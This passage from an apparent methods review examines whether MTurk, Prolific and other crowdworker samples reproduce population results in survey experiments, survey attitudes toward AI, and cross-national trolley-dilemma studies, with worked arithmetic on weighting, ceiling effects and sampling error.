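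Four of the five remaining differences involve students. Students responded three times as strongly as either adult sample to the range of news hours. One of the four differences, from the death penalty experiment, is doubtful. The corrigendum lists a gap of −2.13 between inexperienced YouGov members and inexperienced students, but the effects it lists for the two groups, −1.59 and −0.55, are only 1.04 apart, which would not be significant.

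The one significant difference between MTurk and YouGov is in the airline experiment, where the average effect was 1.08 on MTurk and 0.23 in the YouGov sample. Democrats, the people the article was supposed to affect, are more common on MTurk, but this can explain at most part of the gap, because even YouGov's Democrats, its most responsive group, showed an effect of 0.98. Either MTurk workers responded more strongly than YouGov members of the same party, or chance widened the gap.

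Krupnikov and Levine maintain that the MTurk results still look different in experiments that demand some engagement. Contrary to their theory, independents and Republicans on MTurk responded to the airline article, and inexperienced workers did not respond in the last two experiments. The YouGov results fitted the theory throughout. However, this argument rests on which effects reached significance in each sample, and the effects among MTurk's independents and Republicans did so only at the 10 percent level. In the corrigendum's direct comparisons, none of these groups' effects differs between MTurk and YouGov at the 5 percent level. "Low experience" may also mean different things in different samples, because MTurk workers estimated how many studies they had taken part in, while the researchers had counts for YouGov members and students.

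In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, Coppock reports a correlation of 0.41 between the MTurk and YouGov effects, well below the 0.75 and 0.85 from the larger comparisons. But most of these estimates are very imprecise. Based on the standard errors in the corrigendum, which lists nine pairs of effects, random error accounts for nearly two-fifths of the variance in each set. Even if the true effects were identical in the two samples, the estimates would correlate at only about 0.6, and with nine pairs the correlation could easily fall to 0.4 by chance. Krupnikov and Levine were right to test treatments that should affect people differently, but their samples were too small to show whether such effects transfer worse than others.

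### Traits that are scarce among crowdworkers

Real differences between the samples are more plausible on moral questions where religious people respond differently. In "With God on Our Side", one of the experiments that Mullinix and colleagues repeated, people gave their own opinion on abortion and what they took to be God's opinion, in random order. Americans who considered God's opinion first became more opposed to abortion. The effect was 0.16 points on MTurk and 0.67 points in the population sample. The usual explanation is that many MTurk workers are not religious.

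This explanation seems incomplete, based on a rough calculation. If a treatment affects only one group, and affects that group equally everywhere, the average effect in a sample is proportional to the group's share of the sample. In Berinsky and colleagues' data, 58 percent of MTurk workers and 73 percent of the public reported a religion. If the question about God affected only these people, the MTurk effect should have been about 0.53 (the public's 0.67 × 58/73), but it was 0.16. For an effect that small, the people affected would have to be about four times as common in the public as on MTurk. That is possible if the question affects only the most devout, but the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance.

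A sample's religious makeup could distort results more when believers and non-believers respond in opposite directions, as they may have done in Horton and colleagues' experiment with a Bible passage. A sample with too few believers could then show an average effect in the wrong direction.

Weighting can help only if the sample includes enough of the scarce group. Suppose devout people are 30 percent of the public but 3 percent of a sample of 500 workers. After weighting, only 15 workers would represent that 30 percent, and the standard error of the effect among them would be about 0.5 SDs (2/√15), more than twice a typical effect.

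### Answers already near the end of the scale

In another experiment, Mullinix and colleagues asked people how strongly they supported political equality. Some read that it means making sure every citizen can vote and make their opinions known to the government. This definition increased support less on MTurk than in the national sample (0.40 points against 0.69), perhaps because many of the young, liberal workers strongly support equality however it is defined.

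A ceiling effect could produce a gap of about this size even if the definition were equally persuasive to everyone. Suppose the definition would raise every answer by one point if the scale allowed, but half of MTurk workers and a quarter of the public already choose the top answer without it. The average effect would then be 0.50 points on MTurk and 0.75 points in the national sample. The MTurk effect would be two-thirds of the national one, not far from the observed 58 percent.

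Liberals can seem less affected by a treatment only because they start near the top of the scale and have little room to move. But if liberals in the control condition score near the middle, and the treatment still moves them less than it moves conservatives, a ceiling can't explain the difference.

### Attention and experience

Effects can differ greatly even between two crowdworker platforms. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023), in *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, gave identical questionnaires to people from ten online panels and to a laboratory sample of students. The first of their five studies had 6,438 participants and tested five well-known findings, including the disease problem and the default effect. The default effect is people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, and the researchers tested it with a question about organ donation.

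| Standardised effect | MTurk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Default (organ donation) | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Framing (disease problem) | 0.31 | 0.96 |

The default effect was more than twice as large on MTurk as on Prolific, but the framing effect was three times as large on Prolific. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found the same reversal in a second study with 1,057 new participants, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Across all the panels, larger default effects tended to accompany smaller framing effects. No panel gave consistently larger effects, so researchers cannot correct a panel's results by adding a fixed percentage to each one.

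The results likely differed partly because people on the two platforms take surveys differently. MTurk workers spent less time than average on the tasks and were far more likely to have seen them before. Prolific participants spent more time than average and had about average experience. People who answered more slowly showed larger framing effects and smaller default effects, and people who had seen a task before showed the reverse. This makes sense, since people who skim a question may leave the default in place without thinking, but people have to read the disease problem to notice whether it describes lives saved or lives lost.

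These are correlations, and response time is an imperfect measure of attention because a confusing question also slows people down. In the first study, adjusting for attentiveness, experience and two kinds of intelligence reduced the differences in effect size between panels by only 29 percent on average. With better measures of intelligence, adjusting for the same four traits reduced the differences between panels, in both answers and effects, by 68 percent in the fourth study and 80 percent in the fifth. These traits explained more of the differences than gender, age and education did. Recruiting a Prolific sample with the right mix of ages and sexes therefore doesn't account for some of the traits that seem to matter most.

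Removing careless participants does not fully solve the problem either. In the first study, 64 percent of participants passed both attention checks. When the researchers kept only those participants, the main pattern remained, although the panels differed less. In the fifth study, participants also had to identify which version of each task they had read. Attentive people were better at this and experienced people were worse, but this did not fully explain why attention and experience mattered. *Exposing omitted moderators* (2024), the published version, therefore distinguishes effects on how strongly people receive a treatment from effects on how they react to it.

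The results also cast doubt on old evidence that a platform works. A framing effect of 0.31 is a gap of about 15 percentage points for a choice that splits people about evenly, whereas three teams found gaps of 28 to 38 points on MTurk around 2010. If workers had become more practised or less careful since then, the early replications were a poor guide to MTurk a decade later.

None of the panels was a probability sample, so the comparison cannot show whether MTurk or Prolific was closer to the public. But it weakens the argument that effects from Prolific should transfer because effects from MTurk did. In the third study, MTurk and Prolific participants also differed significantly on the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley.

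### Changes between the two studies

Coppock and McClellan repeated five experiments on 3,504 people from Lucid in March 2016. Four gave results broadly like the originals. The exception tested corrections to a false rumour that the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010, would create "death panels" to make end-of-life decisions for patients without their consent. In the original experiment, also from 2010, corrections from Republicans, Democrats and a nonpartisan group all reduced belief in the rumour. On Lucid, the corrections had smaller effects, except possibly the Republican one.

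The effect differed between the two samples, even though the Lucid participants began with almost the same average belief in the rumour as the original participants (−0.17 against −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1).

Coppock and McClellan think it more plausible that opinions about the law had hardened over six years of political argument. They consider it unlikely that Lucid participants are unusually hard to persuade, because the original sample was also an online convenience sample. If more people on each side held firm views, corrections could become less effective even if the average belief stayed the same. If opinions did harden, fewer people should have answered "not sure" in 2016 than in 2010, which researchers could check.

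Coppock and McClellan acknowledge that this explanation is post hoc. When they compared Democrats and Republicans separately, only Democrats who read the Democratic correction responded significantly differently in the two studies. They cannot say whether the cause was the political climate, firmer beliefs or the two pools of participants. Neither sample was a population sample, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well crowdworkers represent the public.

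Survey pools also change over time. Coppock and McClellan judged Lucid a suitable replacement for MTurk based on their 2016 data, but inattention had become a serious problem by spring 2020, when Peyton and colleagues used Lucid. Coppock and McClellan had warned that success in past experiments does not guarantee future success.

### Judging the risk before running an experiment

A researcher can start with an exercise from Coppock and McClellan, who wrote down for each of their five experiments whom the theory covered and which traits might change the effect. The traits were education, ideology and gender for the welfare question, and attentiveness and party for the rumour. An experiment is at risk of giving different results in the two samples only if one of these traits is much rarer or more common among crowdworkers and there is good reason to think it changes the effect a great deal.

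Researchers can next check whether most workers in the control condition already give the top or bottom answer. A pilot with a hundred workers is usually enough to show this. If most do, the researchers can rewrite the question or extend the scale before paying for the full study. They can also use the pilot to record response times, ask workers which version they read, and find out how many have seen something similar before. Careless reading poses the greatest risk to treatments that depend on a single word or detail.

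If a trait is hard to measure, researchers can inexpensively test whether an effect depends on it by running the experiment on two panels that differ in that trait. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues recommend using the variety of online panels in this way. An effect that is similar in an experienced, hurried panel and an inexperienced, careful one is unlikely to depend much on either experience or care.

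Chance can still produce large differences between small samples. With 500 people in each of two samples, two estimates of the same effect can differ by up to about 0.25 SDs, which is more than the size of a typical effect. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.1 SDs in an effect between samples takes about 12,500 people in all, as many as detecting the same difference between liberals and conservatives. A single mismatch in a smaller study is a reason to repeat the comparison before looking for an explanation.

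The mine experiment raises two of these concerns. Its fictional averages, 4.6 and 3.4, are well away from both ends of the seven-point scale. One concern is that Catholics may respond more strongly than other people, because Catholic moral teaching has long distinguished intended harm from foreseen harm. If they respond twice as strongly and make up 20 percent of the public but only 10 percent of crowdworkers, a true population effect of −1.2 points would appear as −1.1 in the crowdworker sample. The other concern is that crowdworkers may miss the one detail that differs between the two versions, whether the sixth worker's body is what holds back the water. If a quarter of them missed it, an effect of −1.2 would shrink to −0.9. For this experiment, a question that checks whether people noticed the detail would be more useful than a quota for Catholics.

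## How crowdworkers differ from the population in politics, religion and moral attitudes

In the mine experiment, a crowdworker sample with half the population's share of Catholics still gave an effect close to the population's. The average rating from such a sample could still be wrong if crowdworkers differ from the public in other ways that affect how people judge the engineer.

### Age, education and religion

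Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave the same survey to 995 MTurk workers and to 1,000 people chosen to represent American adults. One of the largest differences was in age. Only 7 percent of the workers were 55 or older, compared with 31 percent of the representative sample, and 2 percent were retired, compared with 18 percent. Half of the workers were single, compared with 32 percent of the representative sample, and a third had incomes below $20,000, compared with 17 percent.

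Workers were half as likely as people in the representative sample to have stopped at high school (10 percent against 20), but about as likely to have at least a bachelor's degree (50 percent against 47). The representative sample probably had too many graduates itself, since it came from an online panel company. In a 2024 sample that Ipsos matched to the census on education, 39 percent had a degree.

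Comparing one trait at a time can also hide gaps in combinations of traits. Huff and Tingley (2015), in *Who are these people?*, therefore compared the joint distribution of age, gender and race among MTurk workers with that in the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, a large national survey. If race and age were unrelated, Snowberg and Yariv's percentages would imply about six Black people aged 55 or over among their 995 workers, and 37 in their representative sample. A researcher can give those six workers more weight, but the estimate for older Black people would still be an average of six people's opinions.

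Crowdworkers differ from the population even more clearly in religion than in education. In *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Lewis, Djupe and colleagues (2015) compared five MTurk samples with the 2012 General Social Survey and found the workers consistently less religious. They call religion the platform's "most glaring" demographic difference. Earlier studies of whether MTurk was representative had mostly focused on other traits.

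These gaps vary between sources of paid respondents. Chandler and colleagues found that people from Prime Panels, a service that combines several online panels, were more diverse than MTurk workers in age, religiosity, education and political attitudes.

### Are MTurk's liberals and conservatives typical?

Researchers can easily correct for MTurk's surplus of liberals if its liberals and conservatives resemble those elsewhere. In 2013 Dan Kahan argued on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that MTurk samples were invalid for research in his field, which studies how political identity affects people's beliefs about risk. According to a summary on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, his main concern was that MTurk greatly underrepresents conservatives. MTurk also underrepresents Black Americans, who made up 5 percent of workers and 12 percent of the population.

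Some critics argued that MTurk workers are unsuitable for political research because of how they select themselves into the platform. A conservative who signs up to do small online tasks, for example, might be conservative for unusual reasons. Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner tested this in 2015 by comparing how personality and values related to political ideology in a large MTurk sample and two national samples, one interviewed online and the other face to face. The relationships were substantively the same in all three samples, differing only slightly in strength.

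The averages matched less well. MTurk had too many liberals, and they held more typically liberal values and attitudes than liberals in the national samples. Both differences could skew MTurk results on questions that divide left from right.

Adjusting for ideology corrects only the first problem. In the earlier example, 70 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives accepted an act, which gave 52 percent acceptance in a population that was 40 percent liberal. Suppose 78 percent of liberal crowdworkers accept it, while conservative crowdworkers still accept it at 40 percent. A crowdworker sample that is 70 percent liberal would then show 66.6 percent acceptance. Weighting by ideology would bring this down to 55.2 percent, which is still about 3 points too high.

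### Adjusting political attitudes

The evidence that statistical adjustment can account for differences in political attitudes between MTurk workers and the public is fairly encouraging. In *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples* (2016), Levay, Freese and Druckman compared MTurk workers with respondents to the American National Election Studies. Many of the differences in political attitudes shrank substantially once they controlled for a few easily measured demographic traits. They concluded that the workers did not seem to differ from the public in fundamental ways that researchers could not measure. The Pew Research Center also wrote that recent research suggested sampling and weighting could, with enough caution, address many of the differences.

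But a smaller gap can still be too large for a researcher who needs the public's average. In Mullinix and colleagues' experiment on abortion, weighting closed less than half of the gap between the samples' control-group averages. Adjusting for measured traits also works only when those traits predict the answers. Age, education and religion are strongly related to party politics in the United States, so adjusting for them should help with political questions. It may help much less with a moral question that the parties have not taken up.

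### Prolific and Ipsos samples on the moral status of AI

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, has surveyed Americans since 2021 about whether artificial intelligence deserves moral concern. In late 2024 it gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 adults from an Ipsos sample and 1,510 recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the two sets of responses.

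Ipsos and other companies recruited the Ipsos sample from their online panels to match the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. It was not a random draw from the population, because its members had joined survey panels, as the Prolific participants had, and did not come from Ipsos' randomly recruited KnowledgePanel. Prolific set quotas for age, sex and race. Its sample matched the census closely on age and sex and roughly on race, but differed from the Ipsos sample in many other ways.

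| Characteristic | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Catholic | 28% | 19% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 8% |
| Average ideology (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| No experience with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |

The Ipsos and Prolific samples' answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the survey's items. In the Ipsos sample, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI (AI capable of feelings or experiences), compared with 57 percent in the Prolific sample. Prolific participants also showed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat.

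With samples this large, a gap of about 4 percentage points on an evenly split question is statistically significant, so the 82 percent figure shows that differences were common but not how large they were. The survey's six summary measures give a better idea of size. Judging by the published test statistics, the gaps were about 0.14 to 0.17 SDs on four of them, 0.22 on how much of a mind people attributed to AI, and 0.45 on moral concern for AI. A typical treatment effect in the experiments that researchers repeated on MTurk was about 0.2 SDs. Changing the source of respondents therefore moved most of the six survey averages by nearly as much as a typical treatment would, and moral concern by about twice as much.

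A gap of this size could make a rise in support look like a fall. In samples recruited in the same way, support for the ban was 58 percent in the institute's 2021 survey, 62 percent in its 2023 survey and 66 percent in the 2024 Ipsos sample. If the institute had switched to Prolific in 2024, support would have appeared to fall to 57 percent.

### Why demographics do not explain the gap

Pauketat and colleagues weighted the Ipsos sample on six traits but the Prolific sample only on age, sex and race. The 57 percent figure for the ban therefore still reflects Prolific's surplus of graduates, and one might expect further adjustment to bring the samples together. To check how much the measured traits explained, the researchers used a method called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two averages into two parts:

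Ipsos average − Prolific average = Σ_k b_k × (Ipsos average of trait k − Prolific average of trait k) + unexplained part.

Here b_k is how much the answer differs for a one-unit difference in trait k, holding the other traits constant. The sum is the gap predicted from the samples' differences in these traits. The unexplained part covers unmeasured traits and any tendency for people with the same measured traits to answer differently in the two samples.

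The Prolific participants, for example, scored 0.47 points higher than the Ipsos participants on exposure to AI in news and entertainment. People with more exposure attributed more of a mind to AI, by about 2.9 points per point of exposure according to the published percentages. The difference in exposure alone would therefore be expected to put the Prolific sample about 1.4 points above the Ipsos sample on mind perception, but it scored 5 points below.

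The next table shows the published percentages for all the traits together, converted into points on each scale. A negative number in the fourth column means the traits predicted a higher average on Prolific.

| Measure | Ipsos average | Prolific average | Gap predicted by traits | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 45.61 | 40.62 | −2.21 | 7.20 |
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
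| Treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Activism for sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | −0.10 | 0.35 |

The traits explained 4 percent of the gap in moral concern and 8 percent of the gap in caution. On the other four measures, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed, so adjusting for them would widen the gap. For the treatment of sentient AI, it would more than double, from 0.19 to 0.42. Politics contributed to this, because the Prolific sample's liberal lean predicted higher scores on treatment and activism, but the sample scored lower on both.

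Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to estimate the Ipsos results from Prolific data by adjusting for demographics or keeping only participants who had little exposure to AI. Their data support this for the traits they measured. But the data on income, one of the larger contributors, may be unreliable. Only 6 percent of the Prolific sample reported $100,000 or more, compared with well over a third of the Ipsos sample, even though the Prolific sample had more graduates. Some participants may have reported their own income and others their household's.

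The comparison also cannot show which sample is closer to the public. The Ipsos sample scored higher on all six measures, including both moral concern for AI and fear of it. This might reflect real attitudes, but it could also happen if Ipsos participants were more inclined to agree with any statement or answered more carelessly. In either case, some of the gap comes from how people fill in questionnaires, and true support for a ban could be below 66 percent. Surveying a random sample of addresses, with some statements worded in the opposite direction, would help to settle this.

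Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that advocacy messages that persuade Prolific participants might be less persuasive to the general public, where non-religious people and vegetarians are less common. Their survey provides little evidence for this because it measured attitudes, not the effect of a message.

### Different averages but similar correlations

Snowberg and Yariv compared what people did with real money as well as what they said. They surveyed MTurk workers, a representative sample, about 90 percent of the undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and a smaller group at the University of British Columbia. Among other tasks, participants invested tokens in risky projects, shared money with a stranger, played a prisoner's dilemma and had chances to lie for profit.

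Average behaviour differed between the groups. Caltech students put an average of 59 out of 100 tokens into one risky project, while MTurk workers put in 44. In a second project with 200 tokens, the students put in an average of 143 and the MTurk workers 98. Students at both universities behaved more like the self-interested, calculating person of economic theory than the other groups did.

Caltech students differ from the population in more than gender and race, and weighting on those two traits did little to change their averages. When Snowberg and Yariv reweighted the Caltech sample to match the population on gender, the average investment in the first project fell from 59 to 57 tokens. Reweighting on race raised it to 64, further from the workers' average of 44.

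In 2019, four years after their first MTurk survey, Snowberg and Yariv repeated it with 1,264 responses and half the pay, and got almost the same averages. Participants invested an average of 45 tokens in the first project and 101 in the second, compared with 44 and 98 in the original survey. This is good evidence that the original averages were not due to chance or the level of pay. But repeating a survey on MTurk cannot show whether its averages match the public's.

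The relationships between behaviours were more alike across samples. In all three main samples, people who gave more to a stranger were less likely to choose the selfish option in the prisoner's dilemma and lied less by the study's measure. Snowberg and Yariv calculated 55 such correlations in each sample. At the 5 percent significance level, the MTurk and representative samples agreed on 36 of them, meaning that both showed a positive relationship, both showed a negative one or neither showed a significant one. In the other 19, only one sample showed a significant relationship, so the two never showed significant relationships in opposite directions.

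Agreement on significance is a crude measure, but Snowberg and Yariv's simulations provide a benchmark. They repeatedly split their MTurk participants at random into three groups and compared the groups' correlations. All three groups agreed on the significance of about 37 of the 55 correlations, which implies that any two agreed on about 43. The real MTurk and representative samples agreed on 36, and all three main samples agreed on only 25. The simulations used a 10 percent significance level, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the correlations were similar across samples, though not identical. The clearest exception is that students who did better on cognitive tests were more confident in their guesses, whereas in both adult samples people who did better were less confident.

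Whether the different averages matter depends on the question. In *Beyond the lab* (American Economic Association, 2021), Snowberg gives the example of how much people discount the future, meaning how much less they value money they will receive later. Students discount the future less than others, which matters if a policy depends on the exact rate but not if it requires only that people discount the future.

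### Which moral questions should shift most

The arithmetic from the example with liberals and conservatives can also roughly indicate which moral questions are most at risk. Non-religious people made up 36 percent of the Prolific sample and 22 percent of the Ipsos one, a difference of 14 percentage points. If 80 percent of non-religious people and 45 percent of religious people accept assisted dying, the extra non-religious people would raise acceptance in the Prolific sample by about 5 points (0.14 × 35). If 6 percent of one group and 4 percent of the other accept keeping a lost wallet, the same imbalance would change acceptance by only 0.3 points.

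Errors should be larger when several traits push opinion in the same direction. Being young, liberal and secular all tend to make Americans more accepting of same-sex relationships, and crowdworkers are more often all three. In Berinsky and colleagues' study, 16 percent of workers favoured a constitutional ban on gay marriage, compared with 31 percent of a national panel. Religion alone cannot explain that gap. Even if every supporter of the ban were religious, reducing the religious share from the public's 73 percent to the workers' 58 percent would lower support only to about 25 percent. Most of the gap must come from age, politics or differences between workers and other people of the same religion.

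Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, helps identify other questions at risk. It sorts moral concerns into several kinds, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which is the idea that some acts are degrading or impure even if they hurt nobody. In the theory, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, and conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do. Crowdworkers should therefore be more lenient than the public, on average, about disrespect for parents, flag burning, blasphemy and unusual but harmless sexual behaviour. They should be closer to the public on cruelty, theft and cheating, which people of all politics and religions condemn. Answers to such questions also vary little, which reduces the error. If 95 percent of people condemn an act, the SD of their answers is 0.22, compared with 0.5 when people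 are evenly divided, so by Meng's formula the same correlation between answers and taking part produces less than half the error.

Readers of the engineer story weigh one harm against another, so the liberal and secular lean of crowdworkers may matter less than it would for blasphemy. But people disagree about the question, so something else could still cause a large error. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that even MTurk and Prolific participants differed from each other on the trolley problem.

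Crowdworkers can also differ from the population in large ways that politics and religion don't predict. In the Sentience Institute's survey, moral concern for AI showed the largest gap of the six measures, and politics accounted for less than 2 percent of that gap.

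## Moral dilemma experiments repeated across countries

Most experiments run on both crowdworkers and national samples were about public policy. Projects that put the same dilemmas to people in dozens of countries provide better evidence on moral contrasts. Few participants came from population samples, but they differed from one another in language and culture far more than American crowdworkers differ from the American public.

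### Switch, loop and footbridge

The dilemmas all begin with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it.

In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert a trolley heading towards five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the loop dilemma, the side track curves back towards the five, who survive only because hitting the one person stops the trolley. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

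| Dilemma | The death is a means of saving the five | The bystander uses personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No |
| Loop | Yes | No |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes |

According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm can be permissible as a foreseen side effect of doing good but wrong as a means to the same good. In the switch dilemma, the death is a side effect, because diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. In the other two dilemmas, the harm is a means, because the victim's body has to stop the trolley. A bystander uses personal force when their own muscles move the victim, as in a push.

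The two versions of the mine story are a switch and a loop dilemma with water in place of the trolley. The effect of intention in that story is therefore most comparable to the difference between switch and loop, although many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop is intended. The switch and footbridge dilemmas differ in both features.

### Seventy thousand visitors to a website

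In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website best known for its dilemmas about self-driving cars. Visitors who chose its "Classic" mode saw the three trolley dilemmas in random order, with pictures, in one of ten languages. For each one, they chose what "the man in blue" should do. The analysis covers the 42 countries where at least 200 people answered all three.

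On average across countries, 81 percent chose the sacrifice in the switch dilemma, 72 percent in the loop and 51 percent in the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Smaller studies had left some doubt about whether the loop gets less support than the switch. In an earlier project covering 19 countries, two had slightly more support for the sacrifice in the loop than in the switch, but those two had a median of only 39 people per dilemma.

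The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the order. If an effect is the same everywhere, estimates from countries with few participants will vary widely by chance, while those from countries with many will be similar. The gap between switch and loop followed this pattern, but the gap between loop and footbridge varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones. Using a death as a means seems to lower acceptance by a similar amount in most countries, while the push lowers it everywhere but by varying amounts.

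Acceptance of the sacrifice also varied between countries. Among the Asian countries, it was highest in Vietnam and lowest in China. Americans were much more willing to make the sacrifice than Chinese or Japanese participants, as earlier studies had found. But the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West.

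Awad and colleagues link these levels to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. People have more to lose by voicing an off-putting opinion where friends are hard to replace, and research in Western countries had found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy. Across 23 countries, higher relational mobility was correlated with greater acceptance of the sacrifice in the switch (0.67), loop (0.56) and footbridge (0.64) dilemmas. The association remained after adjusting for individualism, religiosity and national income.

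The link between mobility and acceptance depends heavily on Asia, however. The Asian correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95, but judging by their *p*-values, they come from only six countries, which also differ in many other ways. Mobility was also correlated with acceptance about equally in all three dilemmas, so it may help explain why levels of acceptance differ between countries, but it does little to explain why a push matters more in some countries than in others.

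Awad and colleagues argue that an order found in every country probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. Another reason for caution is that the website's visitors may have shared much of their culture. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional survey, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. They averaged 37 on a scale from 0 (progressive) to 100 (conservative) and 25 on a scale from 0 (not religious) to 100 (religious). Crowdworkers are also, on average, younger, more educated, more progressive and less religious than the public.

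### Moral effects in Many Labs 2

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each sample took part in about half of the studies. Two of the studies each used a pair of trolley dilemmas from Hauser and colleagues (2007). One pair compares diverting a train with pushing a man in front of it. The other pair involves no pushing and differs only in whether the victim's body stops the train.

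The next table shows these results alongside those from the Moral Machine. The comparison with a push uses the Moral Machine's switch and footbridge dilemmas, and the comparison without a push uses its switch and loop dilemmas.

| Percent who accept the act | Side effect | Means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a push, Hauser and colleagues | 89 | 11 | 78 |
| With a push, Many Labs 2 | 71 | 17 | 54 |
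| With a push, Moral Machine | 81 | 51 | 30 |
| No push, Hauser and colleagues | 72 | 56 | 16 |
| No push, Many Labs 2 | 64 | 53 | 11 |
| No push, Moral Machine | 81 | 72 | 9 |

All six differences are in the same direction. But the difference with a push was more than twice as large in the original study as on the Moral Machine, and the share of people who accepted pushing the man ranged from 11 to 51 percent across the projects.

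Awad and colleagues suggest that their high figure may partly reflect a change between generations, since another study found 45 to 60 percent acceptance in such dilemmas among people born after 1990. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Many Labs 2 were 22 or 23 on average when they took part, around 2014, so many belonged to the same generation, yet only 17 percent of participants accepted the push.

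The two projects differed in other ways. Nearly two-thirds of the Many Labs 2 participants were women, while three-quarters of the Moral Machine visitors who reported their sex were men. Visitors to the website judged what the man should do, while Many Labs 2 participants judged whether the act was permissible. The website's visitors also judged all three dilemmas, which may have encouraged them to give consistent answers. The data are not enough to separate these explanations, and only some of them concern who took part.

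The comparison with a push gave a significant result in every Many Labs 2 sample that included it. The comparison without a push was significant in only 18 percent of samples, but this is weak evidence of a failure to replicate because the samples were small. The median sample had 99 people, and at that size, even if the difference were 11 points in every sample, it would be significant only about one time in five.

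Many Labs 2 also included Knobe's story about a chairman who approves a programme without caring how it affects the environment. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that the chairman acted intentionally averaged 5.34 when the programme harmed the environment and 2.17 when it helped. The difference was 1.75 SDs, somewhat larger than in Knobe's original study, and was significant in 95 percent of samples.

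Another study tested moral foundations theory. People further to the right gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.25 in the original study. People further to the left gave more weight to harm and fairness, with a correlation of 0.13 instead of 0.21. A correlation of 0.14 means ideology accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. At least across this mix of countries, a sample's liberal lean would by itself only slightly change the average weight given to authority or purity.

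### How much the samples differed

Klein and colleagues found that 11 of the 28 effects varied between samples more than expected by chance. They also estimated tau, the standard deviation of each true effect across samples. Only one effect had a tau above 0.20, which they regard as moderate variation, and eight others were near or slightly above 0.10. They found little difference between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and samples from elsewhere, and concluded that results depended more on which effect was studied than on who took part.

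This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because nearly half of the 28 findings did not replicate, and an effect that does not exist can hardly vary. For example, people who copied out a story about sabotaging a colleague wanted cleaning products exactly as much as those who copied out one about helping a colleague. Only one of the 11 effects that did vary was close to zero, and most were among the largest. The trolley dilemma with a push and the Knobe effect were both very large, so they belong to the group where variation was most common.

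Whether people took part in a laboratory or online explained very little of the variation. Participants in 79 samples took part in person and those in the other 46 took part online, but all of them filled in the same web-based questionnaire. This is good evidence that the setting makes little difference, but much weaker evidence about crowdworkers, because testing students online changes the setting and not the population being sampled.

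Crowdworkers have often seen classic experiments before, and more than half of these participants said they already knew the kind of dilemma used in the comparison with a push. The effect in that comparison was smaller among them (1.20 SDs) than among the others (1.47 SDs). In the comparison without a push, familiarity made almost no difference to the effect.

### Separating force from intention

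In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested the two features separately. They repeated experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who had found in 2009 that Americans object to personal force mainly when the victim's death is also a means of saving others. Laboratories in 45 countries recruited 27,502 people, whom the researchers grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Each person rated the action in one trolley dilemma and in a matching dilemma about a speedboat and people drowning, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

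The researchers had committed in advance to strict exclusion rules. They dropped anyone who already knew such dilemmas (53 percent of participants), found the questions confusing, failed an attention check, had technical problems or was not a native speaker. These rules removed 81 percent of the sample. As planned, they also ran the analysis including participants who already knew such dilemmas, which more than doubled the sample for testing personal force.

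The table gives the number of points by which personal force lowered acceptability.

| Dilemma and participants | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, all exclusions | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Trolley, familiar people included | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Speedboat, all exclusions | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speedboat, familiar people included | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

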